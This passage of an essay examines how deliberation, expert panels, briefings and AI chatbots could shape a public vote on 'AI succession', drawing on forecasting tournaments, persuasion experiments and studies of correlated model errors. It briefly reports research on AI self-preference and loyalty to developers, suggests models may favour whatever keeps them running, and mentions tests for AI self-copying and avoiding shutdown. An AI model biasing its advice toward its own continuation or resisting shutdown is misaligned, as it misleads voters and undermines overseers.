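| Asteroids and other non-human causes lead to extinction | about 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1 | 6 |

The gap on AI extinction narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger warned against making much of even this convergence. The forecasts were not independent, so the usual significance test is unreliable, and news about AI safety at the time may have reassured the specialists. Dropout may also have contributed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives dropout rates of 51 per cent for experts and 19 per cent for superforecasters. If the more worried specialists were more likely to leave, their median could have fallen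 without anyone changing their mind.

The two groups agreed closely about asteroids, where scientists have a long record of impacts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) observes that they also gave similar answers on other questions with clear past data, such as global warming, but disagreed about events that have never happened. This is roughly what we would expect from Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, because a record of past impacts supplies both the information and an agreed way to use it.

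Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps explain why months of shared argument may not close such a gap. Suppose everyone hears a fact that is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. Someone who started at 0.5 per cent should move to about 1 per cent, and someone who started at 6 per cent should move to about 11 per cent. They would then be further apart in percentage points and nearly as far apart in relative terms. To bring the first person up to 6 per cent, the fact would have to be nearly 13 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. Arguments about unprecedented events, unlike proofs, are seldom that strong.

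In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. They think it would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

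The format may have been partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought participants had spread their efforts too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive and that the team never felt like more than a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

### A closer look with fewer people

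In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, in which 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned spent eight weeks investigating their disagreement, including by video call. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave as their reason that policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI, not that a sceptic had persuaded them.

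Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as it was to large mammals on most continents. Both are reasonable generalisations from history, and nobody could show which one applies to AI.

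Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides. Still, Karger said that a positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, so better tests before a vote might change minds more than further discussion would.

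In a question very close to AI succession, the institute asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since over the next thousand years the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

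These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that deliberation will find the right answer, since at least one group must have ended far from it. But they are also evidence against the fear that discussion leads everyone to the same error, because the participants talked for months, were offered prizes for persuading one another, and mostly kept their own views. Forecasters with strong prior opinions may be harder to influence than ordinary voters, though, and the medians don't show whether people within each camp grew more alike.

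Ordinary people's estimates can be much less stable. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who gave a median probability of 2 per cent that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When it showed the same people the true probabilities of some other unlikely events, their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute later removed the lowest of these examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. An official questionnaire that showed everyone the same examples could therefore move millions of estimates in the same direction without giving voters any information about AI.

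### Informed people who err in the same direction

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but the participants also answered shorter-range questions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. Neither group's typical member beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

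Both groups underestimated AI progress. They had given probabilities for various scores on three tests of language models and for the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent. An AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent.

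They made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. So the two groups erred in the same direction on each technology, despite their different training and their strong disagreement about the end of the world.

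Combining their forecasts still helped. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, because many individual errors cancelled out. Errors that everyone shared remained in the median. Majorities in the earlier models have the same limit, and here it appeared with real forecasters and real outcomes.

A more recent survey had a similar result. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and other forecasters how well AI systems would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* (2026) concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating"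 progress.

That score deserves some caution. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the test had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that four earlier models had already solved three between them. But the score fits the errors that a different group of forecasters made on different tests in 2022. Not everyone was wrong. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030, but an unweighted median gave them no extra influence, and nobody knew beforehand that they deserved it.

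Shared experience and shared habits of thought are more likely causes of these errors than deliberation. The 2025 survey collected individual forecasts, and the 2022 tournament had no comparison group of forecasters who never talked, so neither shows that deliberation caused them. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters regarded recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Months of discussion had not removed that assumption by the end of the tournament, and a public deliberation might not either. Voters who shared it might think they had plenty of time to correct a mistaken policy on AI.

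Accuracy on short-range questions also does not show whom to believe about the long run. In the institute's data, it had almost no correlation with views on existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that forecasters of existential risks get slow feedback and have few good substitutes for the outcomes that matter. The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

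### Can groups improve their moral judgments?

Even perfect forecasts would leave voters to decide what they value. Experiments show that discussion can change moral opinions, including opinions about non-human minds. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms was wrong, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The share of campus meals bought by the meat group that contained meat also fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the charity group's share stayed at 52 per cent.

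This is good evidence that moral arguments can change more than people's answers to a questionnaire. But the researchers could not tell whether the article, an optional video or the discussion caused the effect. Whether the students' judgment improved depends on whether eating such meat is wrong, so people who reject the argument will attribute the result to a teacher's influence rather than to better judgment.

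Groups may also favour one kind of moral answer. Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami (2022) asked groups of four or five to judge dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a greater number of people. Members answered alone, then together, then alone again. Groups accepted such actions more readily than their members did alone, both before and after the discussion. The researchers suggest that sharing the decision reduces the stress of approving something that feels wrong.

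An argument for AI succession can have this form if it asks people to accept the end of humanity in exchange for much more flourishing. Groups across the country might then lean toward "yes" during discussion for a reason unrelated to the argument's merits. A private vote some time later should reduce the effect, since it weakened in the experiment once people answered alone. But the private answer isn't necessarily better, because stress may keep people from accepting a sound argument, or it may help them recognize a bad one.

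Joaquin Navajas, whose experiment with general-knowledge questions found that small groups improved a crowd's estimates, also led a study of moral disagreement (2019). He and his colleagues asked 3,288 people at one live event and 582 at another to judge how acceptable various controversial actions were, and then to seek agreement in groups of three. Groups that reached agreement often included a confident moderate and people whose views were extreme but less certain. Navajas could check the general-knowledge answers against facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, but he had no such check for the moral judgments, so the study doesn't show whether the groups that agreed, or their confident moderates, were more likely to be right.

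Moral expertise is hard to establish for the same reason. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. In a later study, the effect persisted even when philosophers had time to reflect and claimed to know the subject well. Philosophers may still be better at constructing arguments and finding inconsistencies. But a country that asked a panel of them whether humanity's extinction could be worthwhile could not treat the answer as it would the result of a calculation.

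### What could voters gain?

The surest benefit of deliberation is that it can correct factual mistakes. If 52 per cent of voters support AI succession, but 6 per cent of all voters do so only because they think a later vote could reverse it, correcting that belief would reduce support to 46 per cent and defeat the proposal. This can happen without solving the problem of consciousness, and even when scarce evidence limits what pooling can achieve. The gain is largest when a false belief is common, favours one side and is easy to disprove.

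People might also learn what they value. Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, that considered what to do about a controversial road through a rainforest. In *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (2011), he reports that by the end, the jurors' policy preferences matched their beliefs and values more closely than before. He thinks campaign slogans had obscured the connection. The jury had only a dozen members, so the study shows only that this can happen. A voter on succession might similarly discover that she cares less about the survival of the human species than about the lives of the people she knows, or the reverse. That would bring her closer to her full-consideration attitude, even if specialists still disagreed about the facts.

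Voters who disagree about the facts may also find that they agree about what to do. Karger suggested that people whose estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of ten might support many of the same policies. In the institute's smaller study, one sceptic called a 1 per cent risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. By the same reasoning, a voter who gives succession a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster and one who gives it a 50 per cent chance could both vote "no", provided they mean the same thing by disaster. Committed successionists who think human extinction is acceptable will not join them, however high their estimate of the risk.

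Discussion can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez (1995) asked people to predict the results of American football games before and after talking with someone else. The conversations made them surer of their predictions but no better at predicting. The researchers' explanation is that people who have to explain a choice build a better case for it and then find that case convincing. Football fans learn the score within days, but voters on succession would have no such correction. After a weekend spent defending their views, they could easily take their ease in arguing as a sign that they were right.

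Organisers could watch for this by asking participants, before and after the discussion, how they would vote and how sure they are. A rise in confidence could be reasonable if people had corrected a mistake or worked out what they valued. If their factual answers had not improved and they could give no new reason for their choice, the rise would more likely be the effect that Heath and Gonzalez found.

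## Briefings, experts and AI systems as shared sources of error

Millions of people could deliberate about AI succession in separate groups and still take nearly all their arguments from one booklet. Organised deliberation exposes people to more than their usual news and friends, but it also gives everyone the same briefing, few experts and list of options. In the shared-signal model, a wrong signal decides the vote once enough people follow it. Many would follow an official briefing because a committee with members from opposing sides has vouched for it.

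### One briefing, one list of options

A briefing can mislead without containing a false statement. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, only 22 per cent preferred the certain option. A briefing on succession could present the same forecast as a 90 per cent chance that humans survive or a 10 per cent chance that they die out.

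Discussion can weaken the effect of how a choice is described if people arrive with different descriptions. The political scientist James Druckman (2004) found that the effect shrank, and often vanished, when people also read the opposite description or talked with others who had read it. Talking with people who had read the same description helped less. If a whole country reads the same briefing, nobody brings a different description to the discussion.

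An advisory committee whose members disagree will usually catch wording that favours one side, but is less likely to catch an assumption that both sides share. In 2022, specialists and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the risk of extinction, yet both underestimated how fast AI would improve. A committee drawn from the two groups might have approved a briefing that passed this mistake on to every reader.

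Organisers normally give all participants the same briefing, so it is hard to tell how much the briefing matters. They could find out by having two teams write briefings independently and randomly assigning each participant to one of them. A 2-point difference in support for succession between the two groups would mean the choice of briefing hardly matters, but a 20-point difference would mean that the result of a vote after a single briefing depends partly on who wrote it.

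When a ballot on succession offers only "yes" and "no", the way a briefing describes a third option can decide the result without changing what any voter wants. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want permanent human control, 25 per cent want succession now, and 35 per cent want a trial that humans could end. If the briefing describes a trial as a first step towards succession and the trial's supporters vote "yes", "yes" wins with 60 per cent. If it describes a trial as a form of human control and they vote "no", "yes" loses with 25 per cent.

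### Who counts as a balanced panel?

The simplest way to balance a panel is to invite equal numbers from each side, but when most specialists agree, this can give a false impression of how divided they are. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many experts held each view on several questions. When he added a comment from one expert on each side, people distinguished less between questions on which nearly all experts agreed and questions on which experts were divided.

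Organisers could instead match the panel to the balance of expert opinion, but they would first have to decide which fields to include. Suppose 60 per cent of AI engineers and 20 per cent of neuroscientists think that AI systems will soon be conscious. If organisers consult four engineers for every neuroscientist, a slim majority of the experts (52 per cent) will hold that view, but only 28 per cent will if the ratio is reversed. Adding philosophers, historians and religious thinkers would change the figure again, and organisers have no neutral rule for deciding how many of each to consult.

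Choosing experts is harder because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Research on tobacco gives some idea of the danger. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded it was not harmful, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may seek out researchers who already agree with them. But a panel chosen from those authors would have misled its audience either way.

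Employees of AI companies disagree about succession. One told Vox that he could accept humans not surviving, while OpenAI's official position is that people must stay in control. But employees on both sides share an interest in AI development continuing, and probably a high opinion of what AI can do. Balancing those who favour succession against those who oppose it would not correct for either.

Excluding AI company employees would be a mistake, because only they have seen their companies' unpublished tests. They could appear as witnesses to explain how the systems work and what the tests found, while people without financial ties to AI companies choose the panel, write the briefing and lead the questioning. Organisers should also publish everyone's salaries, shares and research grants, although voters may not know how much to discount testimony because of these interests.

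### AI systems as persuaders

Many voters will ask a chatbot, whatever the official briefing contains. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or humans. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a machine.

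The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
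| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

This advantage came largely from the volume of text the AI systems produced. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims, so voters would be unlikely to filter out a chatbot's mistakes.

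When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the effect had faded. The effect of AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A conversation a year before a referendum would therefore matter little unless people had many of them, but one in the final week might matter a great deal. However, the participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies with strangers, and people may hold firmer views about the survival of humanity.

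If both campaigns had equally persuasive systems, their effects might largely offset each other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the systems, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. In a vote on succession, those companies would decide how well voters heard the case for and against their own products.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

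The greater danger is that millions of voters hear the same false claim, which could happen even if they used different chatbots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

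Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, people who have never met will choose it too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that judging whether models agree too much requires first deciding how much agreement to expect, which depends on how difficult the questions are and which models one compares.

The same caution applies to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had three older models estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. It measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors. But subtracting the same outcome from every forecast produces correlation. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters who know nothing about them pick numbers at random between 0.4 and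 0.6. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro's figure shows that the models often failed together, but not that they had the same bias.

Several copies of one model provide even less independent evidence than several different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A voter who asked the same chatbot ten times and got the same answer each time would have little more evidence than after asking once.

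A vote on succession is also about values, where questions may have no correct answer, so it matters whether AI systems answer open questions alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence, but that the models' answers passed that level two to three times as often. They leave open whether the models are unusually alike, partly because nobody had collected human answers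 for comparison.

A later study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), reports that models' answers were more alike than people's in every language tested. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. A voter who switches to another chatbot therefore gets some variety, but probably less than by asking another person.

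It is less clear how far people adopt these shared errors. Spiro looked for signs of them on a forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He found none, but the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The site's users were much better forecasters than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, but voters may have more reason to do so when judging whether a machine can suffer.

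### Advisers with a stake in the answer

AI systems would be both the subject of the ballot and a source of advice about it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that a language model may be nearly impartial on questions in which it has no stake, but that its advice about oversight or replacement could reflect objectives tied to its continued role. A system designed to achieve some goal can have a reason to favour whatever keeps it running, whether or not it experiences anything.

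Researchers have found some partiality in today's models. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), an attempted correction barely helped, and answers still favoured the option associated with the model itself 64.9 per cent of the time. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measures whether models treat their own makers' controversies more gently than other companies', on a scale from −1 to 1. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI scored 0.15, a mild bias in its favour.

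The direction of the bias varies between models. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test in which models estimated the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and some versions of the question named a company. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a slightly higher probability when the question named its developer, Anthropic. Naming OpenAI did not change the estimates from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a lower probability when the question named Google.

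None of these tests concerned succession, and a developer could train its models to give answers that favor either side. A company that opposed succession might train its chatbot to deny having feelings. Every voter who asked the chatbot about its feelings would then get the same denial, whether or not it was true. Voters couldn't correct for such training unless the company disclosed it.

### The Habermas Machine and its successors

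AI systems can also manage the discussion. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. Participants write their opinions, and one language model drafts statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The system uses these predictions to select a statement, then revises it in response to participants' criticisms.

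The abstract of the original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, reports experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, including a virtual citizens' assembly. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, though *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who did so at only just over 56 per cent. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later assessment by some of the developers, reports that groups also ended up less divided. The machine at first represented majority and minority views in proportion, but gave minorities too much weight after the round of criticism. The extra weight makes the statement a less faithful record of the group, although it could be useful if the minority has noticed something others missed.

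The machine looks for statements that people will endorse, which need not be true. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suspect that some of these statements succeed because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. Nearly everyone might accept that "the future should respect all conscious beings" and still disagree about how to vote on succession. Volpe (2025), cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, objects that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

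Later designs would delegate more of the deliberation to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. Lazar and Manuali doubt that such representatives would be as diverse as the citizens they stand in for, and ask how this would affect the application of Condorcet's jury theorem. If all the representatives ran on one model, a mistake in how it handled evidence could affect every vote. Citizens would also miss the chance to change their own minds by deliberating.

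Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, criticise the habit of treating democratic problems as technical ones and cite the Habermas Machine as one example. Lazar and Manuali are less hostile but would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that a losing side can't check how a model turned thousands of opinions into a statement, as it could check a vote count. They would rather use the technology to help citizens find information and moderate online debate.

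### A global consultation through the largest platforms

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 article in the magazine Noema, Hélène Landemore says she would prefer in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. But she fears there may not be time, so she suggests starting with an online consultation run through the largest AI platforms. It would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it.

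Landemore bases her case on speed and reach. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. No government or broadcaster has had two-way contact with so many people. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Landemore thinks a global consultation could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, after which national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly could approve, amend or replace it.

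The platforms can evidently collect answers quickly, but people might not deliberate well on them, and a billion users is only about an eighth of humanity. The main objection is that a handful of models would ask the questions, explain the issues and summarise the replies. Landemore acknowledges this and cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found some of the models more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. She says that having several models debate one another would leave a record of their disagreements, but that a few companies would still control them all.

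Human interviewers and summarisers have biases too, but Lazar and Manuali reply that one person can process only so much, so the biases of many people tend to cancel out, whereas one model can repeat its bias across every reply. A tally by 1,000 clerks who each misread some answers in their own way may still be roughly right, but if one model treats every religious objection to succession as a worry about jobs, religious objections disappear from the report.

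Landemore's plan is meant to produce a constitution for AI, and it suits that purpose better than it suits a vote on succession. In a succession vote, chatbots would ask people whether systems like themselves should take over, and then report the answer. The order of the stages is also a risk, because later assemblies that begin with the models' draft may keep its assumptions even when they change its conclusions. Some assemblies should therefore write their own draft before seeing the models' draft.

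### Could AI bring in neglected arguments?

AI might also make voters' errors less alike. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that AI tools can organise thousands of contributions while preserving minority positions that would otherwise be lost. In Fort Collins, Colorado, such tools helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long replies about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg adds that AI could translate between participants, explain technical documents in plain language and check facts during a discussion.

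An AI system could help when a discussion stops because the leading side thinks it has won. It could present the case for succession if nobody in the group supports it, and remind a complacent majority of evidence that nobody has mentioned. But if the same system does this in millions of groups, any weak or unusually effective argument it presents will affect all of them in the same way. Giving each group a different selection from a large collection of arguments written by people would avoid some of this problem.

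AI tools can also leave out arguments they are meant to preserve. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 describe its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might merge these into a general category or drop them. He wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve rare views as well as human summaries do, and would bar any tool that fails. Organisers of a debate on succession could run such a test by planting a few unusual but important arguments among the contributions and checking whether they appear in the summary.

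### Separate assemblies with separate briefings

The most direct way to avoid errors from a shared briefing is to use more than one briefing. Several countries could each hold an assembly with its own briefing, experts and organisers, and none would see the others' conclusions until all had finished. This separates participants more fully than dividing one deliberation into small groups, which would still share the same materials.

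Separate briefings might each be worse than a single one from the best available team, but using them can still be worthwhile. Suppose one assembly with the best briefing would reach the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and five assemblies with ordinary briefings would each do so 70 per cent of the time. The majority of the five would be right about 84 per cent of the time if they erred independently, but only 70 per cent of the time if they all made the same mistakes.

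Independence would be hard to achieve where specialists are few. If the world had 60 experts on machine consciousness and each assembly chose 12 at random, any two assemblies would share two or three on average. Organisers could allow each expert to advise only one assembly, but the experts would still have read the same papers and attended the same conferences.

If assemblies with different briefings agreed, it would be good evidence that no single briefing, moderator or charismatic expert had produced the result, but it would not rule out a mistake common to all their cultures. Suppose again that each of five assemblies is right 70 per cent of the time, and that both answers seemed equally likely at first. If the assemblies err independently, a unanimous verdict is right with probability 0.99. If there is a 30 per cent chance that their shared culture determines all five verdicts, the culture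 is itself right 70 per cent of the time, and the assemblies otherwise err independently, that probability falls to 0.78.

In this example, a four-to-one verdict would be better evidence than a unanimous one, with a 0.93 probability of being right. A single dissent shows that the shared culture did not determine the outcome, so the four that agree count as separate judgments. Real cultures influence assemblies without fully determining their verdicts, so the effect would be weaker, but organisers should not treat unanimity as the best result.

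Agreement among assemblies would be more informative if they came from countries with different religions, political systems and relationships to the AI industry. But all their members would still be human, and a committed successionist could compare them to juries made up entirely of one party to the dispute. This objection has some force if there is a right answer independent of what the voters would choose. It has much less if the right answer is whatever they would choose on full consideration, because the vote is then supposed to reflect human values.

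### Adversarial review

Organisers could also have the opposing sides criticise each briefing before anyone else reads it. Each side would write its own case, answer the other's and list what it thought the briefing had left out. Someone else should challenge the assumptions both sides share, since neither side has a reason to.

There is a precedent in consciousness research, where supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed in advance on experiments that would count for or against each theory. In 2025, a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published results from 256 participants that challenged important claims of both theories. The dispute continued, but the two sides had found weaknesses that each might have overlooked in its own theory. Voters would learn more from such a test than from another debate between the same two experts.

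### Several AI systems, or none

Using chatbots from several companies would be better than using one, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that five would be worth far fewer than five independent advisers. Companies may train on much the same text and learn from one another's methods. Before relying on a mixture, organisers could test the systems on questions with known answers and choose ones that make different mistakes. They could also ask each system for the strongest case for each side, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made models' answers more varied.

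Tighter limits might help more. According to its progress report *Eighteen months in, Democratic Commons charts a path for bias-aware AI*, the French organisation Make.org lets the AI in its consultation tool ask only neutral follow-up questions. Organisers could also cap the length and pace of replies, since AI systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when they had to write at human speed. But a capped system would still be as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, so it should not argue for only one side.

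Some assemblies could use no AI. Their members and some of their experts would probably still consult chatbots at home, so the separation would be incomplete. But if assemblies with and without AI reached very different conclusions, voters would know that the tools had affected the result, though not which result was better.

### Deliberating again over several years

Landemore wants several years of human deliberation to follow the fast consultation if time permits. Repeating the deliberation helps when a decision is irreversible, because researchers may find new evidence between rounds and the effects of a persuasive conversation or a frightening news story have time to fade. Each round can also have new members, experts and briefings, which makes one poor choice of materials less likely to decide the outcome.

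The reasons people give would be as informative as their votes. Suppose an assembly opposes succession because AI systems fail a particular test, and five years later the systems pass it. If a new assembly still says "no" but gives a different reason, its members may have found a better argument, or they may have kept the old conclusion and looked for something to support it. Organisers could guard against the latter by asking each assembly to write down in advance what evidence would change its mind.

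Later assemblies, like the respondents to later polls, would know what earlier ones had decided. Recording members' private views before deliberation would help less, because the earlier verdicts would already have been in the news. Waiting could also make voters more dependent on AI. By the third round, chatbots might be writing much of what people read about succession, and many participants might have grown up asking them for advice. An assembly held before then would have less evidence, but the AI systems it was voting on would have less influence on its judgment.
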